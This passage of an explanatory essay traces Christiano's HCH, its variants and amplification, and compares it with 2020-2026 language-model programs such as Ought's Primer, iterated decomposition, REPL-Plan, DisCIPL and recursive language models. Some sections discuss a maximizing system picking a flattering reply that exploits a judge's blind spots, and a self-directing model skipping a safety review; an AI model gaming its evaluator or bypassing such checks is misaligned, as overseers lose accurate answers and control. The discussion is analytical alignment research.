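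Christiano expects $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ to make worse predictions in general, but people can train it. They can give someone access to the current $P$, record the person's answer and train on that, whereas nobody can record an answer from the ideal tree.

In max-HCH, the person evaluates answers instead of writing them. A reinforcement learning algorithm $A$ learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score well. Max-HCH is $A$'s output when it maximizes the evaluation of a person who has consulted max-HCH.

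The market version is a market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting the same market. For a yes-or-no question, a contract could pay a dollar if the person says yes, so a price of 70 cents would mean roughly a 70% chance of a yes. Someone would still have to actually answer some of the questions, or the bets could never be settled.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, everything a copy knows about the problem has to fit in the question and replies he receives. People now call this version weak HCH.

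Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives sorting a list of a million elements as an example of a task that HCH can't do. Ought assumes that each worker has 15 minutes. At 250 words a minute, a worker could read fewer than 4,000 words in that time, so the top copy couldn't even read the whole list.

The remedy is to use pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A copy can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. For example, the question might be "Sort #1", where #1 opens to "the list that starts with #2 and continues with #3". Copies can then split the list and pass on the parts without any one of them reading all of it. Pointers also work on small problems. In Ought's example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5019 asks a copy for 300 times 5019. With pointers, that copy can pass on the 5019 without looking at it.

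In strong HCH, a pointer can also refer to another copy of Hugh. As Ought describes it, a copy who sends a message to such a pointer gets back a reply and a new pointer to the recipient as he is after the exchange. The old pointer still refers to him as he was before, so the asker can go back and try a different question on someone who hasn't heard the first one. The asker can also pass a pointer to a third copy, who can continue the conversation. Ought credits this idea to Christiano's post "Strong HCH".

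Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH a little differently, with copies that talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu warns that most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", whereas Christiano by then meant the strong one. The chain-of-thought program and its relatives pass plain strings from call to call, so they are closer to weak HCH.

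Both versions are hard to carry out with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it twice, or pause him while he waits for a reply. Ought prefers to have a different worker take over after each reply, using only the written notes. It also considers requiring the worker to write a simple program that combines the replies when they arrive. Each person in the tree would then write something like a small cascade.

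### HCH as the limit of amplification

The operator $\text{Amp}(M)$ in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* is $H^M$. If imitative amplification converges, then $M = \text{Amp}(M)$, which is the HCH equation with $M$ in place of HCH.

Let $M_0$ be a model whose answers are useless, and suppose each round of training produces a perfect imitation of Hugh consulting the previous model. Then $M_1$ answers as Hugh does on his own, $M_2$ answers as Hugh does when his helpers are lone Hughs, and $M_n$ answers like a tree with $n$ levels. If Hugh has time for one division but not eight, $M_1$ can answer whether 17 divides 391 and $M_2$ can answer whether 391 is prime. $M_3$ and later models give the same answer as $M_2$ because the question doesn't need more levels.

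Real training doesn't produce perfect imitations. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any mistake that one round of training leaves in the model can mislead the person who produces the training answers for the next round.

Zhu thinks people often misunderstand how HCH relates to the trained agents. He advises picturing a "corrigible" assistant in each box of the tree, rather than a human. Roughly, this assistant is very cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseer when unsure. The claim is that an HCH would approve of how the trained agent thinks, although the agent never thinks like an HCH. Zhu admits that he is still confused about what this claim means.

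### Christiano's hope and his doubts

The realizable variants can't be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside them. Christiano's best case is that they match its capability and are also aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, at least if the person is prudent and wise. He doesn't know whether they can match it, but his intuition is that max-HCH probably can and the other two probably can't.

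He gives no reason for this intuition, but the 391 example suggests one. $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ has to output what the person would say, even when $P$ has better information. But a learner in max-HCH can submit any answer the person would rate highly, including one the person would never have thought of.

Christiano also sees a tension between safety and capability. Hugh might refuse to act on arguments he can't follow, which would protect him from manipulation but also make him miss any good ideas he can't follow. Christiano leaves open whether a prudent person can be both safe and capable.

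A commenter, cousin_it, asked what the tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per copy, and one day of thinking per copy. Christiano's rough guess was that it could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

Such a tree contains $1 + 10 + \dots + 10^9$ copies, or about 1.1 billion, which together do about three million years of work in a day each. That is as much as 12,000 people would do in 250 years, roughly the time physics took to get from Newton's calculus to general relativity. Christiano's guess would be reasonable if only the total amount of work mattered, but no copy works for more than a day, and cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked what a typical day would look like at each level of the tree, and nobody in the thread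 answered.

Whether a tree can replace a long education seems to depend on how much of what a person learns he can write down for someone else to pick up quickly. One of Zhu's arguments doesn't address this. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points multiplies the time by 100, so someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. Even if those made-up numbers are right, they apply to one person who remembers his own earlier work. Zhu concedes that building a rocket sounds difficult for weak HCH if the people in the tree don't know calculus. He thinks strong HCH could manage by accumulating knowledge in the shared memory, with the people working like ants in a colony, but he is unsure of the details.

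Some tasks are hard to split. Translators, for example, often can't explain why a sentence sounds right. According to Zhu, Christiano responded that at some point one has to rely on a statistical regularity without breaking it down further. Hubinger raises a similar worry that a tree of people might not be able to reproduce flashes of insight. He adds that decomposition only has to work for the trained people who would supply the data.

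Richard Kennaway, another commenter under Christiano's post, objected that even a machine faster than Hugh would only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if HCH is supposed to define what Hugh would conclude given plenty of time, then giving the answer he would eventually reach is a success.

The hope that HCH would be aligned has its own critics. Hubinger explains the basic idea that a tree made only of people gets all its optimization power from people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. None of that power should come from memetic selection, in which arguments spread up the tree because they are catchy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, objects that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, also published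 by MIRI, argues that if the parts carry out an optimization algorithm that none of them understands, none of them can tell whether it is being used for good or evil. The copies who divided 391 were in the same position, though in that case it did no harm.

### Three readings of HCH

People often talk past each other about HCH because they take it to be different kinds of things. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi separates three ways of looking at it. He first rules out the idea that HCH explains a natural phenomenon, as a theory of lightning does, because there are no considered judgments in nature to check it against.

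Shimi's first reading treats HCH as a philosophical abstraction, a clean version of people's vague intuitions about good judgment, such as the intuition that an enlightened judgment shouldn't change without new information. On this reading, HCH succeeds if it is simple and fits the intuitions that matter for aligning a question-answerer. Shimi gives a possible counterexample, adapted from an argument by Joe Collman about debates between AI systems. If Hugh is altruistic and cares about consequences, he may decide to use his reply to write about something far more important than the question. A town that asks about its bridge might get a cure for a disease, which could be the best thing for the world but isn't a good judgment about the bridge.

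HCH can also serve as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than an ideal but less concrete than a training procedure. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they had all the facts and had thought everything through. Coherent extrapolated volition provides a target but no structure for building anything, while HCH at least provides a tree to approximate. On this reading, one assumes HCH is aligned and asks how closely and efficiently a real system can approximate it. Shimi places Ought's experiments with people under this reading, so their results are evidence about capability, not about whether HCH is aligned.

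Finally, one can treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine with a person in place of the basic operations, and ask what it can compute and with what resources. Nobody can specify a person formally, so researchers have to replace the person with a Turing machine or with an oracle that has some assumed properties. Abram Demski, for example, modelled HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, a kind of random machine that can answer questions about itself without contradiction. He found no reason to expect HCH to have, by default, the guarantees of rationality that a rival formalism called logical induction provides, though assumptions about the person might supply them.

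Cascades best fit the reading of HCH as a computation, since a program of model calls is already a formal object. They are less closely related to HCH as an alignment scheme. They have very little connection to HCH as an abstraction of good judgment, because Dohan and colleagues do not claim that a language model's answers represent anyone's considered view.

### Conditioning and max-HCH

HCH only runs forwards, so its closest counterpart to conditioning on a verdict is max-HCH, the only one of Christiano's variants that includes a verdict on a proposed answer. Neither Christiano nor Dohan and colleagues draw this comparison, and the resemblance is only partial.

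Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $a$ and $v(a)$ the probability that the judge approves it. Conditioning on approval gives each answer a probability proportional to $p(a)\,v(a)$. Max-HCH looks for the answer with the highest evaluation, which here means the highest $v(a)$, and $p(a)$ drops out. Suppose there are three possible answers to the question about the bridge:

| Answer | Chance the model writes it | Chance the judge approves | Probability after conditioning |
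|---|---|---|---|
| A careful plan for repairs | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| A hasty plan to close it | 39% | 50% | 28% |
| A flattering reply with no real plan | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Conditioning returns the flattering reply about 1% of the time, because the model rarely writes it, while a perfect maximizer always returns it. The two methods converge as the program requires more independent approvals of the same answer, because the weight of an answer after $k$ approvals is $p(a)\,v(a)^k$. In this example, the flattering reply overtakes the careful plan at the twentieth approval.

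Conditioning limits the damage from a judge's blind spots as long as the model rarely produces answers that exploit them. Max-HCH has no such protection, and because its judge takes advice from max-HCH, the advice may have the same faults. In a version of his post on Arbital, Christiano contrasts max-HCH with an algorithm that maximizes the score HCH would give. He thinks this algorithm would be much more likely to produce good actions, but conventional methods can't train it because nobody can supply HCH's scores.

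## How close to HCH were the programs people built between 2020 and 2023?

HCH needs perfect copies of a person, but the first round of amplification needs only a person and a model that can answer easy questions. By 2020 OpenAI had such a model, GPT-3, and people could use it to try splitting up problems without training anything.

### Amplifying GPT-3 by hand

Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, used GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, working through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid version ran on the model. He first asked how to sum a list recursively. GPT-3's first method took an item out of an empty list. A later one halved the list and then halved the halves. Robertson objected that the size of the pieces would depend on the length of the list, and GPT-3's memory was "not fantastic". He steered it towards removing one item at a time.

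Robertson then ran two copies of GPT-3 side by side. One copy read the list and wrote out its first item and the remaining items. The other read the running total and that item, and wrote their sum. He carried the text from one copy to the other until the list was empty. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were correct (9, 12, 16 and 21), though he had to rerun GPT-3 twice when it wrote something that wasn't an answer. GPT-3 did worse with larger numbers. It gave 483 for 455 + 38, which is 493, and after some instruction on carrying digits it gave 1,241 for 115 + 23, which is 138.

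This is very nearly the $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ of Christiano and colleagues, with Robertson as the expert $H$ and GPT-3 as the model $X$. Their experiments had used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human, so Robertson was trying out the human role they had skipped. But he didn't train GPT-3 on the results. Neither copy could consult anyone, so the tree had Robertson at the top and a single layer of model calls below him.

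One reader commented that people would tend to share the GPT-3 demonstrations in which it was hardest to see how much the human did, but thought that only a little of this was happening here. That seems like an underestimate, since Robertson chose how to split the problem, wrote the prompts, moved every string and decided when to try again. GPT-3 supplied single steps that were easier than the problem, as a helper in HCH does, but no helper was ever in Hugh's position of splitting up a question and consulting helpers of its own.

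### Bureaucracies of prompts

Programmers can write code to do what Robertson did by hand. In *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast written as a year-by-year story, Kokotajlo (2021) expected the first "prompt programming bureaucracies" in 2022. He meant code that combines several functions, each of which puts a prompt into a large trained model and returns the output, much as an office combines its employees' small tasks. In his example, a user asks for a USB stick, and a top-level program passes the request to a "smart buyer" program, which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and buys one.

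The idea is about as broad as a language model cascade, without the probability theory, but it is further from HCH. A programmer gave the smart buyer the single job of buying things, whereas every node in HCH is the same person and can take any question.

Kokotajlo was right about the date, since LangChain and Dust, two early toolkits for chaining model calls, both appeared in 2022. He also expected that the first bureaucracies would not be very useful, and that developers would later train a whole bureaucracy at once by reinforcement learning instead of relying on prompts alone. HCH isn't trained this way, because that would mean changing Hugh until the tree's answers scored well, and the tree would then no longer define what Hugh himself thinks.

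### The Primer's recursive program

Ought, by contrast, started with HCH-like trees and came to these programs later. Its earlier projects include Mosaic, a prototype web app for splitting questions recursively with pointers. Ought's list of the project's work, *Factored Cognition*, dates the *Factored Cognition Primer* to September 2022. *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022) announced the primer together with Ought's Python library, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). In that announcement, Ought wrote that it wanted to advance process-based supervision, in which people check the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its results.

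ICE runs programs called recipes and records every function's inputs and outputs, which the programmer can browse as a tree. The programmer can also choose who answers the calls. In machine mode, a language model, usually GPT-3, answers them. In human mode, the person at the keyboard answers every call, and in augmented mode, the person starts from the model's answer and can change it.

The program closest to HCH comes from a chapter on amplification by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, who cite Christiano and colleagues. In simplified form, it looks like this:

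```
answer(question, depth):
    background = nothing
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = sample(model, "write 2-5 subquestions", question)
        for each q in subquestions:
            add q and answer(q, depth - 1) to background
    return sample(model, background, question)
```

The user supplies a question and a depth. Suppose the question is what effect creatine, a dietary supplement, has on cognition, and the depth is 1. Since the depth is above zero, the program prompts the model for two to five subquestions that someone could answer without seeing the original question. GPT-3 wrote five: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits for cognition are, and what its side effects on cognition are.

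Next, the program runs itself on each subquestion with the depth reduced by one. The depth is now 0, so each run skips the splitting and calls the model once. The program then pastes the five subquestions and their answers into a new prompt, under a line describing them as relevant background information, adds the original question and calls the model a final time. If it started at depth 2, it would first split each of the five subquestions into subquestions of its own.

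With five subquestions every time, a node above the bottom level needs two calls of its own, one to split the question and one to answer it. The total number of calls at depth $d$ is therefore

$$C(d) = 2 + 5\,C(d-1), \qquad C(0) = 1,$$

which gives 1, 7, 37 and 187 calls for depths 0 to 3. The program runs the subquestions in parallel, so the time it takes grows with the depth and not with the number of calls.

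For the creatine question, the answer at depth 0 was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. The answer at depth 1 was that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding nothing significant. The answer at depth 2 was that the evidence is inconclusive and more research is needed.

The answers became more cautious with depth, but splitting the question may not be why. The third subquestion, how creatine affects cognition, is the original question in slightly different words. GPT-3's answer to it already mentioned mixed evidence, memory and reaction time, and the final answer mostly repeats it. A second attempt at the original question might have done as well. Stuhlmüller and colleagues show one run at each depth and don't score the answers, so the example shows how the program works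 but not that depth makes it more accurate.

### How the program differs from Hugh

The model writes the subquestions, as Hugh does, but the program controls when it writes them and roughly how many. When Hugh wanted to know whether 391 is prime, he first asked for the primes up to 19 and then asked about each of the eight. A node in the Primer's program can't do this, because the model has to write all its subquestions before it reads any answers, and the prompt asks for at most five. The model also has to write subquestions even when they don't help. At depth 2, "What is creatine?" gets its own subquestions, although GPT-3 could answer it directly. Stuhlmüller and colleagues set both problems as exercises, in which the reader changes the program so that the model asks one question at a time and decides when to stop.

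The program is closer to HCH in the information it gives each node. It doesn't show a node the question that its subquestion came from, so the prompt calls for subquestions that can be understood on their own. In weak HCH, too, a copy of Hugh is given only what the question contains.

A node in this program can only ask and answer questions, whereas Hugh might have a calculator, a web browser and an afternoon to think. The Primer does have recipes for web search, calculation in Python, debate and step-by-step reasoning, and they help. The basic question-answerer calculated that $500 becomes $1,034,957.29 after 16 years at 3.7% interest, while the recipe that could run Python gave the correct $894.19. Another recipe has the model choose between searching, calculating and reasoning. The model gave searching a probability of 99% for the population of Germany, and calculating more than 99.9%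 for $\sqrt{2^8}$. But it chooses only once, and asking subquestions isn't one of the options. A later chapter proposes a recursive answerer whose nodes can use all these methods and ask their questions in sequence. This would be much more like HCH, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues left it as an exercise. They never wrote the chapter it builds on, about choosing several actions in a row, though they point readers to a sample program for it.

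At the depth limit, the model has to answer without help, however hard the subquestion is. HCH sets no limit, so a copy of Hugh who finds his question too hard can always split it again. The program at depth $d$ corresponds to $M_{d+1}$ in the sequence of models $M_1, M_2, \dots$ that approaches HCH, with GPT-3 in place of Hugh.

The limit also causes a problem higher up, because the program passes every answer up as background information, right or wrong, and the node above cannot check it. Adding a verifier wouldn't have helped much with the models of 2022. In the Primer's example, Beth bakes 96 cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The model gave the correct answer, 6, a 7% probability of being right, or 32% when the answer came with full working. When it checked the four steps of the working one by one, it gave them 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%, which multiply to 18%.

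By running the same program in human mode, one person can carry out a version of HCH at a keyboard. The person writes the subquestions, answers each one, and then uses those answers to answer the original question. At depth 1 with five subquestions, he answers seven prompts. The main difference from HCH is memory. When he answers the subquestion about creatine, he remembers why he asked it, which a copy of Hugh wouldn't know.

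### Iterated decomposition

Ought's next project used far more model calls but moved further away from HCH. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how they improved programs for Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. In each round of iterated decomposition, a developer rewrites the program and the model mostly stays the same. Iterated amplification, despite its similar name, trains the model again in each round.

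The developer starts with a simple program and runs it on questions with known answers. When the program gets one wrong, the developer opens the trace in ICE, looks for the step that failed, and repairs it by splitting it up, giving it more context or changing its prompt. The developer then runs the program again, and repeats this process until the results are good enough or the time and money run out.

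Reppert and colleagues started with Elicit's existing program, in which a small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question and a version of GPT-3 answered from the top paragraph alone. They improved it on two tasks involving randomized controlled trials, medical studies that assign participants to groups by chance. The first was to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and the groups in each, and to describe how well participants kept to the treatment (adherence). They then tried the program from the second task on QASPER, a set of questions about natural language processing papers. The table shows the share of correct answers on test cases they held back during development.

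| Task | Test cases | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The QASPER result is the most reassuring because Reppert and colleagues hadn't developed the program on those questions. The result for placebo descriptions is the least reliable because it rests on 20 cases, of which the first program got five right and the last program got thirteen.

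The adherence task shows how the repairs worked. The starting program made 64 errors, and in 51 of them it wrongly reported that the paper didn't mention adherence. The traces showed that the first step was to blame every time, having picked a paragraph without the answer. The new version prompted GPT-3 with one paragraph at a time and measured how likely it was to reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." The score was

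$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens of that sentence and $x_{<i}$ is all the text before token $i$. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low score means that the model found the sentence a poor fit and the paragraph probably contains an answer. The program kept every paragraph that scored below a threshold.

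Dohan and colleagues had suggested something similar for verifiers, weighting runs by the model's probability for a fixed sentence. Here the program used that probability to select paragraphs. The new selection step alone raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding worked examples by experts to the final prompt raised it to 70%.

More steps didn't always help. Reppert and colleagues also tried a step that reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded the unnecessary ones, but adding it to the new selection step lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%.

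On the placebo task, the step that most resembled human reasoning was nearly useless. When Reppert and colleagues read a trial themselves, they looked for the groups of participants and checked whether one of them received a placebo. They wrote this into the program, along with a simpler check that went through the paper paragraph by paragraph. In the traces, the simpler check accounted for almost all of the improvement. Whenever the check based on groups found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and returned "unclear". A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", with no language model, classified 94% of the trials correctly, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

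These gains may not carry over to current models. Reppert and colleagues say their programs helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better. Their model could read about 4,000 tokens at a time, and putting as much of the paper as possible into one prompt scored 69% on the placebo question, no better than the starting program. A model that reads 100,000 tokens can take in the whole paper at once, so this kind of splitting has less room to help.

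The developer in this workflow plays part of Hugh's role by deciding how to split the problem, but does so once, in advance, for every paper the program will read. The repairs also depend on knowing the right answers, which Reppert and colleagues had for all their test cases. HCH is supposed to define good answers to questions that nobody has answered well yet.

### Recursive programs and fixed pipelines

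Reppert and colleagues reviewed 35 works on models that reason in readable steps, including *Language Model Cascades* and the Primer, and thanked Christiano for his thoughts on task decomposition. So by January 2023 Ought was drawing on writing about both cascades and HCH, though the review doesn't compare the two.

Few of the works they describe recurse, meaning that they apply the same procedure to the parts of a problem as to the whole. One is a 2021 program that summarizes sections of a book and then summarizes the summaries. Another is LAMBADA, which works on simple logic problems by breaking a statement into the statements that would prove it, and those into others, until it can prove or disprove each one. *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, which came out later in 2023, describes a method in which a model generates and answers subquestions until it has enough information to answer the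 original question. The method improved accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and logic. It is more like HCH than the Primer's method because the model determines when it has enough information, whereas the Primer uses a fixed depth.

| Program | Who splits the problem | Recursive? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson's list sum (2020) | Robertson | Yes, by hand | The list is empty |
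| Book summaries (2021) | The program | Yes | One summary covers the book |
| LAMBADA (2022) | The model | Yes | Every statement is proved or disproved |
| The Primer's question-answerer (2022) | The model, on the program's schedule | Yes | A depth that the user sets |
| The placebo program (2023) | The developers | No | The program reaches its last step |
| Socratic Questioning (2023) | The model | Yes | The model has enough information |

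Most other programs of the period were fixed pipelines like the placebo program. Reppert and colleagues call nearly all existing programs fairly simple, even those that make hundreds of model calls, and to some extent they include their own. They hoped that models would eventually design and repair such programs while running them, an idea that researchers pursued in 2025 and 2026 with recursive language models.

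Ought's tools have changed little since 2022. The Primer is still online, with the same chapter unwritten, and its instructions for installing ICE still specify Python 3.9 to 3.11, which suggests that nobody has developed the library much since then.

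## Who decides which calls are made, the programmer or the model?

In most cascades built between 2020 and 2023, a developer chose the steps in advance. But Dohan and colleagues write that a cascade "supports arbitrary control flow and recursion", so a programmer can also write one in which the model picks every call, as the person does in HCH.

None of the six programs in the appendix of *Language Model Cascades* calls itself. In each one, the programmer decided which kind of call follows which before any question arrived. At the end of the paper, Dohan and colleagues suggest that someone could search for a cascade that solves a given task "rather than assuming a fixed probabilistic program structure". So in 2022 the notation allowed the model to choose its calls, but the examples didn't use this option.

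### Three ways to ask whether 391 is prime

In a fixed graph, every run makes the same calls in the same order. The chain-of-thought program, which has a question, a thought and an answer, is an example. To decide whether 391 is prime, the model has to recall the primes up to 19 and try dividing by each of them within a single thought. A programmer who expected this question could write a graph with a separate call for each of the eight divisions. But eight divisions are enough only for numbers below $23^2 = 529$, so the graph would be one call short for 541.

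In a loop such as the selection-inference program, the model's output determines how many rounds run, up to a limit, which is five in this program. If each round tried one prime in order, the program would try 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and then answer without reaching 17. The programmer could raise the limit, but every round would still consist of selecting facts and drawing an inference from them, whatever the question.

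In the third grade of program, the model chooses the calls themselves:

```
node(question):
    notes = nothing
    repeat:
        step = sample(model, "answer, or ask one subquestion", question, notes)
        if step is an answer:
            return step
        add step and node(step) to notes
```

For 391, the model might first write "What are the primes up to 19?" The program runs itself on that question, the new run answers immediately, and the list goes into the first run's notes. The model can then write "Does 2 divide 391?" and continue down the list until it gets a yes at 17, the seventh prime.

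This is how a node in HCH works. Hugh couldn't have planned his eight questions about division before reading the reply to the first, and a fixed graph has no place for a question that depends on an earlier reply. The code also contains nothing specific to numbers, so the same program can take the town's question about its bridge. The programmer still decides that a helper sees only its own question and that replies go into the notes, but Christiano's definition of HCH fixes much the same things.

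The Primer's question-answerer falls between the loop and this program, since the model wrote the subquestions but on the program's schedule.

### Programs whose shape is random

Researchers often draw a probability model as a graph, with a circle for each random variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. Someone has to draw this graph before the first run, so every run has the same variables. The program above has no such graph, because a run has one variable if the model answers at once and many if it works through the primes.

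Probabilistic programming languages can handle this because a random draw can determine whether the next draw happens at all. People call such languages universal when they allow unrestricted recursion as well. Dohan and colleagues describe them as extending graphical models to distributions whose size and "shape" are themselves random. The probability of an answer is still a sum over runs, but the runs can have different lengths:

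$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_{\text{runs ending in } A} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid c_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the string that call $i$ returned, $c_i$ is the prompt for that call, and $n$ is the number of calls in that run.

Suppose the model answers the question about 391 directly 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases. The other 40% of the time, it asks for the primes and is then right 90% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$, even though the two kinds of run share almost no variables.

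If the number of calls is limited, one could draw a graph with a node for every possible call and mark the unused ones. With up to nine subquestions per node and three levels below the top, the graph would have $1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820$ nodes, and Hugh's run on 391 would use ten of them. Without a limit, the graph would be infinite.

Recursion also makes it harder to name variables, since each variable in a cascade needs a unique name. The Twenty Questions program adds the round number to the name, as in "bob 3". A recursive program would need to include the whole path from the top, as in "the answer to the second subquestion of the first subquestion".

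### The case for fixed steps

*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) makes the best argument for letting the programmer decide. It embeds a model in an ordinary program that tracks the state of the task, so each call receives only the information its step needs. This keeps contexts short. Each step can also have its own prompt, whereas a single prompt covering several steps is longer, and its examples for one step can interfere with another. Because every step has a defined input and output, the programmer can test it alone.

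The example program answers yes-or-no questions from a large pile of paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. It picks out the relevant paragraphs, then builds a chain of reasoning one step at a time. At each step, it generates several possible next steps, each with a different paragraph in the context, and extends the chain that ranks highest. Asked whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests, it wrote four steps, which named the band members, said that they aren't police officers, concluded that they couldn't perform lawful arrests, and answered no. The context for the third step included a paragraph explaining that only police officers may arrest people.

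Testing each step separately helped Schlag and colleagues improve the first part of their program. They initially prompted models to classify a paragraph as relevant or not. On a balanced test set, where guessing gets 50%, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model scored 53% and the best alternative 62%. They then ranked the paragraphs by the probability OPT assigned to the question when it followed each one. With 100 paragraphs per question and only one relevant, this method ranked the relevant one first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. The finished program did 6.4% better than chain-of-thought prompting, with no fine-tuning.

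A model that chooses its own calls while answering a question has no test set, so it could not have discovered that its relevance judgments were close to guesswork. Schlag and colleagues add that a model can't see the probabilities of its own output, so it couldn't have come up with the ranking method during a conversation.

Fixed structure is still common in commercial software. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes a customer-support agent with separate prompts for routing, answering from retrieved documents, selecting tools, reviewing safety and summarizing, which run in a graph with branches and retries. It argues that what matters in such systems is the behaviour of the whole, such as success rates, cost limits and stability when the model changes. A fixed graph makes some of this easier to guarantee. The programmer can make the safety review run before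 every reply, while a model that chooses its own calls could skip it.

Schlag and colleagues also state the main drawback, which is that the programmer has to understand the correct procedure and the model can't depart from it. This is reasonable for finding evidence in paragraphs, but HCH is supposed to work on questions for which nobody knows the procedure. Even for easier tasks, people can be wrong about how they solve them, as Ought found with its placebo program.

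### Models that write the program

From 2024 on, several groups had models write code that calls models. The code can still use loops, variables and exact arithmetic, but the model decides what the code does instead of the programmer.

*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes REPL-Plan, a system in which the model works in a read-eval-print loop (REPL), a coding session that runs each statement as soon as it is entered and prints the result. The model can call a function that doesn't exist. Normally this causes an error, but REPL-Plan opens a new session named after the function, where the model works out what the function should return. In one example, the model is looking for products that match a description and calls `filter_page`. In the new session, it calls `parse_items` to find the links on the page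 and `item_matches` to judge each product.

If the model calls the same function again, the child session continues from its earlier history. In this respect REPL-Plan is more like strong HCH than weak HCH.

On shopping tasks on real websites, REPL-Plan reached 39.6% of an expert's score on the complex tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that doesn't split the task and 0% for THREAD, which recurses in text but not in code. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, THREAD did almost as well as REPL-Plan (95.5% against 97.0%), so code seems to help mainly with long web pages. People also had some influence on how tasks were split, because the model saw expert demonstrations.

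DisCIPL, a 2025 system by Grand and colleagues, divides the work between two models. A large model, the Planner, reads the task and writes an inference program in LLaMPPL, with a step function that extends and scores the text and a check function that tests the result. Many copies of a small model, the Follower, then run the program, and sequential Monte Carlo or importance sampling allocates the attempts. If the program fails with an error, the Planner gets the error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.

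This comes close to the search for programs that Dohan and colleagues left for later. The program $\pi$ is a string that a model samples, so it is simply another random variable. Leaving retries aside, the probability of an output $x$ is

$$p(x \mid \text{task}) = \sum_{\pi} p_{\text{Planner}}(\pi \mid \text{task})\; p_{\text{Follower}}(x \mid \pi),$$

which is a cascade whose first variable happens to be code. The Planner's code can also read the probabilities that the Follower assigns to text, so a model can now use the kind of score that Schlag and colleagues thought only a programmer could use.

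Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL on writing under strict constraints, such as producing a sentence with an exact number of characters or with certain words in certain positions. The Planner was GPT-4o and the Follower was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The table gives the share of outputs that met all the constraints. The puzzles include poems, grant proposals, travel plans and shopping lists with a budget.

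| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| Llama running GPT-4o's program, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1, a reasoning model, alone | 95% | 99% | 82% |

The small model running GPT-4o's program did better on sentences and puzzles than GPT-4o alone, so GPT-4o could describe how to solve some tasks that it couldn't reliably solve itself. The small model's sentences were less fluent, though, and a judging model rated them 5.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.1 for GPT-4o's own. The program's structure also mattered, since only 11% of sentences met the constraints when the Follower wrote each one in full before the program checked it.

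People did some of the planning here as well. Grand and colleagues wrote a sample program by hand for each type of task. When the Planner worked on one type, they showed it the samples for the others. The Planner's programs did nearly as well as the hand-written ones on sentences but fell further behind on puzzles.

In DisCIPL, the Planner writes its program before any Follower produces output, like Hugh writing out full instructions for his helpers and then leaving the room. A Follower can't plan or ask for help. For 391, a Planner could write code that requests the primes and loops over them, but it would have to choose that method in advance, whereas Hugh can change his approach after reading a reply.

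### Recursive Language Models

Recursive Language Models (RLMs) remove that restriction for the model at the top. Prime Intellect, which has made RLMs a major focus of its research, dates them to a blog post by Alex Zhang in October 2025. The full paper, *Recursive Language Models* by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), followed on 31 December. Its latest revision was on 11 May 2026, according to *long context needs recursion not bigger windows*, a summary on a personal site.

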